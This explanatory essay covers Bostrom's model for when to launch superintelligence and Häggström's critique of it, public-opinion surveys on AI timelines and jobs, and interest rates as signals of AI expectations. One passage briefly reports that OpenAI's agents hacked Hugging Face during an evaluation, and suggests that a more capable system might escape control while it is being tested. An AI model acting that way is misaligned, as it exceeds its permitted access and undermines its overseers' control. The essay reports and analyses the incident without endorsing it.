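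Delays of a few weeks are clearly possible, since Anthropic has begun one. Nobody has yet shown that rival states could keep up a delay of ten years. The AI Futures Project's own researchers are uncertain about this. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, lists research still needed on whether the plan is feasible or even desirable, and would like people to work out competing plans in as much detail.

### Nick Bostrom's case for accepting some risk

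In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) assesses delay from a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist or who will exist whatever is chosen. He applies this view to people alive today. On this view, human extinction is terrible because it would kill about eight billion people, but the loss of everyone who might have been born later does not count.

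Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so before long. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which other writers have used. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of age-related and other medical conditions, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could find treatments for nearly all of them.

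His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without it, and that with it, medicine would keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. A person who faced that same risk every year could expect to live about another 1,400 years.

Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if:

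(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

1 − x > 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.03

x < 0.97

So launching increases the average person's life expectancy as long as the chance of universal death is below about 97%. At a 90% risk, for example, life expectancy would be 10% of 1,400 years, or 140, which is still much more than 40.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. Bostrom repeats the calculation with a gain of only 20 years, so that people live for 60 more years instead of 40:

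(1 − x) × 60 > 40

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.33

The break-even risk falls from 97% to 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, each year would count double and the break-even risk would be 67%.

The average of 40 years hides large differences between people. The table repeats both calculations for three ages, using the remaining years in the 2026 life tables:

| Age in 2026 | Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk if people then live 1,400 years | Break-even risk if they gain 20 years |
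|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 14.5 | 99% | 58% |
| 30 | 48.0 | 97% | 29% |
| 0 | 73.8 | 95% | 21% |

Age hardly matters when 1,400 years of life are at stake, but it matters more when the gain is only 20 years. A launch with a 40% chance of killing everyone would then raise a 70-year-old's life expectancy and lower a 30-year-old's. Bostrom similarly argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

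### How long it is worth waiting

Researchers can use a delay to make AI safer, so the choice is not really between now and never. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage every year while people continue to die at the usual rate.

Suppose the risk of dying in the launch starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year cuts it by five percentage points, to 45%. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss is only about 1.25 points and waiting is worth it. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, while the number of deaths during the wait stays about the same. The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would lose as many lives as it saves.

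Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time implies a simple rule for the risk at that moment:

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + s)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40), m₁ is the yearly death rate afterwards (1 in 1,400) and s is the rate at which the risk falls. When the risk falls by 10% a year, s is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far. The table gives the waits for other starting risks, using the same formula.

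| Risk today | Falls by 1% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year | Falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch can be favoured when safety progress is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work, or when it is very slow, because waiting mainly means that more people die before the launch. The best wait is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but real.

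Three further assumptions change the best wait. One is discounting, which gives less weight to years of life that are further away. Most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries ahead, so discounting makes it less attractive to take a risk now. Another is the quality of life, because people lose more by waiting if life after the launch will be much better. Starting from a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formulas give these results:

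| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| No discounting, life no better than today | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount a year, life no better | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount, life twice as good | 6.7 years |
| 3% discount, life ten times as good | 4.1 years |
| 3% discount, life a thousand times as good | 3.6 years |

The last two rows are close together because even a wonderful future is worth nothing to people who die in the launch. Discounting has the opposite effect when life will be much better afterwards. If life will be ten times as good, discounting shortens the best wait from 9.1 years to 4.1, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life to begin.

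The remaining assumption is that extra years matter less to somebody who already has many. Few people would toss a coin between living twice as long and dying at once, even though the toss would leave their life expectancy unchanged. With a typical estimate of this reluctance from health economics, the wait of 6.7 years in the table becomes about 8.4 years. Bostrom finds that this caution lengthens the waits without changing the general pattern.

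### Why he would pause late

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom separates the time it takes to build a system from any pause between building it and using it widely. He expects a pause to help safety most just after the system is built, because researchers can then test the real system and use its abilities in their own work. Until then, they have to study weaker models and guess which methods will carry over. He expects very rapid progress on safety for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

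In an invented example, a year of waiting before the system exists cuts the risk from 30% to 27%, while a year of work on the finished system cuts it from 30% to 15%. About the same number of people die of other causes in either year, so the later year is a much better use of time. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause in his calculations is often a few months or a few years, and in some cases he finds it best to speed up the earlier stage so that work on the finished system can begin sooner.

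Test results should also affect the length of the pause. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes a test 80% of the time, and one with an 80% chance passes 20% of the time. If a system was equally likely to be either kind at first, two passes would make it 16 times as likely to be the safer kind as the other. The same tests would do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom therefore prefers a rule to a fixed launch date, with an early launch if a system keeps passing and a longer wait if it fails.

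The waits in Amodei's plan also come after a company has trained a model, so they are closer to this idea than Plan A or Ord's moratorium. But Bostrom assumes that people can study the finished system without losing control of it. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any launch. If a much more capable system could do something similar, the months of testing would be dangerous, and stopping earlier would look better.

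Bostrom is more worried about what a badly designed pause could do. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, or move the work to secret military projects. Governments might build an oppressive surveillance system to enforce it, or never lift it. He thinks the least dangerous pause is one that a leading company takes while it is ahead, because it ends when a competitor catches up. He admits that such a pause would be short, because the leaders are only a few months ahead. Ord, by contrast, prefers a moratorium because he does not want development to resume unless somebody has made the case for it.

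### Objections to the calculation

These results depend heavily on the assumed life extension. Superintelligence might not find a way to stop ageing, or its owners might not share the treatment with everyone. Even if there were only a 10% chance that a successful launch would bring 1,400 years, and people otherwise lived for 40 years as before, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk would still be 77%. The break-even risk stays high because a small chance of an enormous gain dominates the average, which many people consider a poor reason to risk everyone's life.

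The best wait is much longer if the gain is smaller. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, and the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 19 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be about 6%.

Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom considers this possibility but does not estimate its likelihood. In his example, age-related decline slows by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with no more risk of death than they now face in ten. Anyone who expects such treatments soon should therefore favour a longer delay. Bostrom agrees, and has told critics that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make waiting less harmful.

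Leaving out future generations changes the answer far more. In the simple model, a one-in-three chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of a third of the population, even though in the second case the survivors could rebuild and have children. Bostrom himself used to emphasise this difference. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström recalls a 2013 paper in which Bostrom judged that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives.

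About 62 million people die each year. By that earlier estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by less than a millionth of a percentage point would be enough to justify a year's delay, even if AI would have prevented all those deaths. In the person-affecting model, a further year of delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about two percentage points.

Even people with limited concern for future generations could accept a much longer delay. Suppose someone would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

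Bostrom has replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more complicated ethics, so its implications are worth working out. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on current services than on nuclear waste or climate change. Most budgets fit that description, but a government that cares less about future people than about its own voters can still object strongly to a one-in-three chance that there will be no future people.

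Bostrom has also said that the 97% figure marks only the point at which life expectancy stops rising under his assumptions, and does not mean that such a risk is acceptable. In the paper he writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first. Bostrom had planned to include an analysis that counted future generations, but left it out because the paper was already long, and says he may never write it.

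Besides a long and pleasant life for themselves, many people now alive want their children to grow up safely and humanity to continue. Bostrom considers some of these wishes, noting that a grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild who has time to wait, while the grandchild might want an earlier one to save her. He concludes that these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be true of how long to wait, but it does not address parents' wish that their children not die in the launch, or the wish that there be grandchildren at all.

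Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept such bargains. He guesses that most would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. That is only a guess, but disputing it would require evidence that people want very long lives enough to take that risk. Bostrom does have evidence that old people value more time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But their reluctance to give up life doesn't show that they would gamble it on an early launch.

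The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, because a heart patient can refuse the operation but nobody can opt out of a superintelligence launch that might kill everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Even with a majority vote, voters' interests would conflict, because some of the oldest and sickest would die waiting for a launch that most young people could safely put off.

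## How nearness affects public attitudes

Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Pollsters have not asked people worldwide that question, but they have asked people in a few countries what they expect from AI and when. The public generally expects slower progress than experts do. They also expect less good from AI and, more surprisingly, fewer disasters.

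The two most relevant studies had different results on whether people who think an upheaval is close worry more about it and want governments to do more. An experiment that gave people different dates for the same forecast found almost no effect, while a survey about the end of the world found that people who think it is near are more willing to support drastic action.

### What people expect, and by when

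In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees for *The AI expectations gap*. They listed eight kinds of work, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would do each as well as a skilled professional. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the employees thought it would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

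The two groups differed even more about their own jobs. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work, compared with only 5% of American workers. On average, the staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their work by then, and the workers thought 28%.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey by 박정환, reports that between 12% and 21% of the public respondents answered "don't know", depending on the question, and that Sacher and colleagues left those people out. The 39% who expected a Nobel-level discovery were therefore only about 31 to 34% of everyone asked. The summary also reports that when the pollster repeated the survey in late September with 7,613 people, the figure rose from 39% to 44%.

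Among both the public and Anthropic's staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. The public seems to reason about jobs much as the staff do, but to start with lower expectations of what AI will be able to do. The staff chose to work at an AI company and use its best models every day, so they are not a neutral standard of comparison.

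Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into an economic model. The median American's answers implied that the economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. But when Karger and colleagues asked the American public directly for a growth forecast, the median was 2.5%. Either people don't work out what their expectations imply, or the model overestimates how quickly AI's abilities would produce growth.

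Americans are more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state, shared by 64% overall. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an online poll of more than 7,300 adults in October 2026. People who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 percentage points, but people who thought it would create more jobs were outnumbered by those who disagreed by 30 points.

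Young adults have changed their minds the most. Cross (2026) reports in *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey* that 73% of Americans under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. A majority of them, 55%, are now more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, which Pew had not found in this age group before.

There is less evidence from other countries. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take a survey between June and October 2024, and 1,026 replied. Respondents said whether they thought AI would ever lead to each of six outcomes and, if so, how soon.

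| Outcome | Swedes who think AI will lead to it |
|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
| A major increase in unemployment | 40.9% |
| A major improvement in living standards | 40.3% |
| A major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| Machines that can do all types of jobs as well as people | 28.4% |

Respondents typically expected the medical breakthroughs within six to ten years, and machines that can do every job in more than 20 years, if at all. "More than 20 years" was the latest option available, so it is unclear how many of those who chose it expected to live long enough to see such machines. But only 28% thought the machines would ever exist, so at most 28% could have expected to see them.

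The bottom two rows are puzzling because more people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines to match humans at every job. Some of them may have pictured an AI that escapes human control but can't do manual jobs such as plumbing. Others may have judged each outcome by how familiar it sounded, since films have shown far more rogue machines than fully automated economies.

### The public and the forecasting panel

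The Forecasting Research Institute asks the public many of the same questions it asks its experts and superforecasters. It has not published when the public expects AGI, but the other answers show how far apart the groups are. The table uses surveys from spring 2026, except for the last row, which comes from an earlier survey described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

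| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours? | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| How large will AI's impact be by 2040, on Silver's scale? | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Will AI's effect on the US over 20 years be positive? | 42% say yes | 57.5% say yes | 69.8% say yes |
| How likely is a major AI disaster by the end of 2050? | 35% | 62% | 70% |
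| When will three companies with five or fewer employees each be worth $10 billion? | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |

Each level on Silver's scale represents ten times the impact of the level below, so the gap of 0.8 between the public and the experts is roughly a sixfold difference in expected impact. On average, the experts expect AI to have an impact something like that of electricity, while the public expects one closer to that of social media, well short of civilisational disruption. The public's average barely changed between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

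The forecasts about eight-hour tasks are the easiest to check. In May 2026 the best published time horizon at 80% success was 3 hours and 6 minutes. If it has kept doubling every 3.6 months, the recent rate for horizons at 50% success, it would have passed eight hours about five months later. The public's forecast would then be more than ten years too late, and the superforecasters' more than a year too late.

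The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defined a disaster as any event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public thought such a disaster about half as likely as the experts did, but was less hopeful about AI's overall effect. Many people who dislike AI may expect a steady loss of jobs, skills and companionship rather than a catastrophe. Two-thirds of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and the experts agreed.

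The last row shows that the public does not always choose later dates. A tiny company worth billions is easier to imagine than a percentage score on a software test, and news reports about young founders may have made such companies seem close.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that most Americans it surveyed expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, but few thought this would happen soon after AI matched human experts. Kokotajlo and his colleagues do expect it soon after, because they think AI will automate AI research. This difference matters more for the shortest forecasts, because somebody who accepts the Kokotajlo group's date for expert-level AI but has not heard the argument about self-improvement would still think there was plenty of time left.

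### One forecast with three dates

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether an earlier date makes people more worried. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), their article in *The Journal of Politics*, reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in a wide range of professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group saw no timeline.

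Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's. They rated their confidence in those estimates and their worry about losing work. They also said whether they supported a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody, whether or not they work), money for retraining, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's account of how distance changes the way people think about events. People picture a distant event in general terms and a close one in practical detail. Someone planning to move house next year thinks about a fresh start, but a week before the move is thinking about boxes and the van. A threat in 2060 should therefore seem like an abstract trend, while one in 2026 should bring to mind next year's rent. If practical detail makes a danger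 feel more real, the people who read "2026" should have been the most worried and the most supportive of government help, and those who read "2060" the least.

Shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job loss, or support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the group that had read none, but no difference in the policies people wanted.

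Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. According to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), from Menon's university, UC Merced, the researchers suspect that people found the distant forecast more believable. In March 2024, a respondent whose colleagues nearly all did the same work as the year before could conclude that it was an exaggeration to expect machines to replace them by 2026.

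This explanation is plausible but doesn't fully fit. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 group worried more about losing work within the next decade. Read literally, the forecast implied that their jobs were probably safe until long after that. A 40-year-old in 2024 will be 76 in 2060 and most likely retired. People may have ignored the year and remembered only that sensible-sounding experts expected AI to take jobs, or they may have assumed that the losses would begin decades earlier.

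The result could also be due to chance. Comparing each of three groups with the group that saw no timeline, on at least seven questions, gives 21 or more comparisons. At the usual threshold for significance, about one of those would look significant by chance even if the forecasts had no effect. Menon and Zhang did not test the credibility explanation directly, for example by asking people how much they believed what they had read.

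The experiment also could not have detected small effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that divides opinion evenly, a difference of less than about six percentage points between two groups of that size could easily be due to chance. The findings are good evidence that a date in a short text does not greatly change people's views, but they do not rule out a shift of three or four points.

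### Whether it would still hold

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, and the result could have changed. In March 2024, few well-known experts defended a date two years away. By November 2026, Christiano was giving about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. If people discounted the 2026 forecast because it sounded absurd, an equally close date should worry them more now.

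People who ignored the 2026 warning were also largely right. AI has not replaced workers across most professions, and the evidence on whether it has hurt employment at all is mixed. People who remember that warning may trust the next one less, even if the evidence for it is better.

Menon and Zhang described the public's expectations as "remarkably stable". The 12-point rise among young adults in Pew's surveys makes that claim harder to defend, at least for that age group. Their views changed over two years, perhaps because they had used AI themselves or had trouble finding a first job, experiences very different from reading one paragraph with a date in it.

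Later experiments have varied the message rather than the date. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. A change of 2.6 points would probably have been too small to detect in Menon and Zhang's smaller groups.

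The same people were badly informed about the technology. Asked whether language models work by prediction, by a fixed set of rules, or by copying how the brain works, only 24% correctly chose prediction. Someone who doesn't know what a language model does has little basis for judging whether 2026 or 2060 is more likely, and may reasonably ignore both.

Battiston and colleagues also describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) that made the threat seem closer in another way. Workers watched a video of a language model performing the main task of their own occupation. This changed their support for policies that restrict technology, such as a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Construal level theory covers this kind of closeness too, because it treats time as only one form of psychological distance. An event can also seem distant because it is far away in space,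 happens to other people, or is unlikely. A forecast for 2026 may have seemed near in time but unlikely, and the second impression could have offset the first. Workers who see a machine do their own work have much less reason to doubt the threat.

Longer exposure to the arguments may have a larger effect than reading a paragraph. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and a fifth lowered them. But the audience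 had chosen to attend and answered immediately afterwards, so we can't tell from these figures how the wider public would react or whether the change lasted.

A new version of Menon and Zhang's experiment could settle much of this fairly cheaply. It would use updated dates, such as 2028, 2032 and 2062, and ask people how believable they found each one. If worry has grown along with belief in the near dates, disbelief probably limited worry in 2024. If people now believe the near dates and still don't worry, there must be another reason.

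### People who think the end is near

Matthew Billet and colleagues found that nearly a third of the 1,409 Americans in their main study believed the world would end within their own lifetime. Their paper, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive…*, also includes six pilot studies with 2,079 participants in all. They developed their questionnaire with Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

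The questionnaire measures five aspects of these beliefs, which UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* lists:

- how soon the end will come
- how far humans will cause it
- how far God or other supernatural forces will cause it
- how much influence a person has over the outcome
- whether the end will ultimately be good or bad

Billet and colleagues then asked about five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological. People who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and were more willing to support extreme action against them. People who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention. Somebody who expects the end next year as part of God's plan may see no reason to stop it, and may even welcome it.

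The study is about the end of the world in general, and AI is only part of one of the five categories. It is also correlational, since Billet and colleagues measured people's existing beliefs and did not change anyone's expected date. The link could therefore exist even if nearness had no effect on what people support.

People who think the end is near can be more likely to support drastic action simply because anxious people are more likely to hold both views. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people are anxious by temperament, and that 60% of them think the end is near and 60% support drastic action. Among the 700 calmer people, both figures are 20%. Suppose also that within each group, people who think the end is near are no more likely than the others to support drastic action. Of the 1,000 people, 320 think the end is near, and 136 of those (about 43%) support drastic action. Only 184 of the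 other 680 (27%) do, and anxiety explains the whole difference.

Billet and colleagues call the beliefs "uniquely predictive", which normally means that the link remains after allowing for other things the researchers measured. That makes it less likely that another trait explains the link, though they may not have measured the trait that matters. The influence could also run the other way, if people who want drastic action on climate change come to believe that time is short because their allies say so.

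This finding also makes polls about AI harder to interpret. If nearly a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime for one reason or another, a poll in which a third expect catastrophe from AI may reflect that older belief as much as any view about AI. Pollsters could check by asking the same people about nuclear war, climate change and divine judgement.

### Reading a date and believing one

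The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because Billet's respondents believed the end was near, while Menon and Zhang's had only read that AI was near. Those who read a forecast expected automation only slightly sooner. If they did not come to believe the forecast, the experiment cannot show what effect believing it would have.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Billet asked about threats to humanity and extreme measures against them, while Menon and Zhang asked about job loss and about support for ordinary government programmes. An American who opposes a basic income on principle may oppose it just as firmly whether the technology is expected in two years or thirty-six.

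People's beliefs about what will cause an upheaval may shape their attitudes as much as when they expect it. In Billet's survey, people who thought both that the end was near and that humans were responsible supported stronger action, while belief in divine control was linked to less support for prevention. Many people may see AI's advance as beyond anyone's control, even though humans build it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, about half of Americans expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards, while only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. People who expect to be ignored have less reason to demand action, even if they think the change will come soon.

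How soon people expect a catastrophe could well affect their attitudes, especially when they think somebody can still act, but neither study demonstrates this. Menon and Zhang randomised the date, but this didn't change beliefs much. Billet measured strong beliefs in a study that had no randomisation. Menon and Zhang also describe their experiment in the abstract as part of a larger body of research in which making a risk feel closer often fails to increase support for policies against it.

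### AI as an election issue

Most Americans in both parties say they want more AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, while 8% think it has done too much. Even among people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43% wanted more regulation.

Campaign groups report even larger majorities. The Future of Life Institute found that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers can prove advanced AI safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. Only 17% chose no regulation over an outright ban, but only 21% chose a ban on more powerful AI when it was paired with a different policy. Most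 people seem to want something in between, so a pollster can produce a large majority for or against a ban by changing the alternative.

Agreeing with a policy in a poll takes no effort, and very few people base their vote on that policy. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* observed in May 2026 that AI was still not among the 20 issues Americans considered most important, though in January it had been the fastest-rising issue. In the three countries Battiston studied, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% signed one.

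Battiston and colleagues also offer an explanation for why politicians are reluctant to campaign on AI. Their invented statements changed which policies people wanted but made them less willing to sign a petition, and reduced support for the most one-sided petitions. Party leaders usually raise an issue to energise supporters, but raising AI seemed to calm them. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on 6,056 Americans and Canadians, is less reassuring. It found that beliefs about who wins and loses from AI already follow party lines, and concluded that politicians could easily exploit those beliefs. Both studies could be right if the divisions exist but nobody has yet found a message that turns them into votes.

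The American elections of November 2026 gave some indication of what such a message might be. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states on data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, 2026). Capital B, a news organisation, reported that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and the AI industry's groups had done poorly.

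Voters could oppose a data centre without having a view on when superintelligence will arrive, because the building would stand in their own county and the electricity bill would come every month. They voted on 3 November, two days before METR published its report on Anthropic and a week before Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027, so the results can't show how the public would respond to that evidence.

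Candidates who campaign on the more distant dangers have a harder task, since voters must first believe a disputed forecast. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, tried one approach in August, when it told groups of conservatives and liberals about both present problems and future risks. It found that AI's association with science fiction and Hollywood gave people a familiar reference point. The conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, but they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. The liberals also liked the specific measures, though some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them.

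## How expected dates affect money, work and family plans

Savers have more at stake in AI forecasts than voters do, because money saved for 2060 is useful only if its owner is alive then and still needs it. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone or to make everyone rich. If enough people expected either outcome soon, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up interest rates. Economists have therefore searched the bond market for signs that investors take the forecasts seriously.

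### Why catastrophe and abundance both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a textbook formula for the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation. They count the risk of death as part of people's impatience. Giving that risk its own term makes the formula:

r = ρ + m + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much people prefer spending now because it is sooner), m is the yearly risk of death and g is the yearly growth in spending per person. The remaining term, σ, measures how fast extra spending loses its value as people get richer. When σ is 1, a person who spends twice as much gets half as much benefit from one more dollar. People who expect to be much richer later will therefore lend today only if the interest rate is high.

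Suppose impatience is 1% and σ is 1. With ordinary growth of 2% a year and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3%. If growth rises to 10%, the rate is 11%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 2% risk of extinction every year, the rate is 5%. At that level of risk, humanity has an even chance of surviving until 2060.

Economists usually put σ somewhere between 0.5 and 5, and the choice matters a great deal for growth:

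| What people expect | Real rate if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 2% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| 10% growth | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% growth | 16% | 31% | 61% |

The last row is the growth rate that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well.

All these figures assume that people are certain about the future, and doubt makes the effect much smaller. If investors see a 20% chance of extinction within 30 years and otherwise expect ordinary growth, the 30-year rate rises by only about three-quarters of a percentage point. A 20% chance of unlimited wealth can't raise it by more than that either, because lenders still have to save for the 80% chance of ordinary growth. A 20% chance of extinction within ten years adds more than two points to the ten-year rate, so shorter bonds are a better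 test of the shortest forecasts.

Growth does not always raise interest rates. Chow and colleagues mention that people may save more as a precaution if AI makes their own future less certain. New products could also keep extra money valuable even to rich people, who would have good reason to save if they could buy another fifty years of health. The link between extinction risk and interest rates has fewer exceptions in theory, but it still depends on investors believing in the danger.

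### Bond yields in 2022 and 2026

At the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, 30-year US government bonds that protect against inflation paid a real rate of 1.6%. The average for the year was 0.7%. In the online essay that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

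In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates on inflation-linked bonds have tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Based on that pattern, the American ten-year real rate at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year for a decade, which is too slow to include an AI boom. But the pattern comes from only about thirty years of overlapping data, and nothing like an AI boom happened in that time.

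The argument assumes that investors who expect a catastrophe would trade on it. But a trader who expects extinction gains from the bet only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the profit. If the catastrophe never comes, the trader may lose their job. Most households have not heard the argument and will not change how much they save. Low interest rates in 2022 are therefore good evidence that few investors with money to move expected upheaval soon, but weaker evidence that upheaval was far off.

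Real rates have since risen a long way, so anybody who took the bet in 2022 would have made money. *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) gives the ten-year American real rate in early December 2026. *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (Tipswatch, 2026) reports that the government's August sale of 30-year inflation-linked bonds brought the highest rate since 2001, though the government sold no new ones between 2001 and 2010.

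That doesn't show they were right about AI, because a great deal else has changed. The rise in the ten-year rate would mean that investors now see about a 13% chance of extinction within ten years only if fear of extinction explained the whole rise and nothing else had changed. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) also lists heavy government borrowing, solid growth, expected increases in central-bank rates and the end of central banks' bond buying. It includes AI partly because companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in the whole of 2025, and lenders wanted higher returns to absorb them. Borrowing to build data centres raises interest rates even if nobody who buys the bonds expects AI to transform the world.

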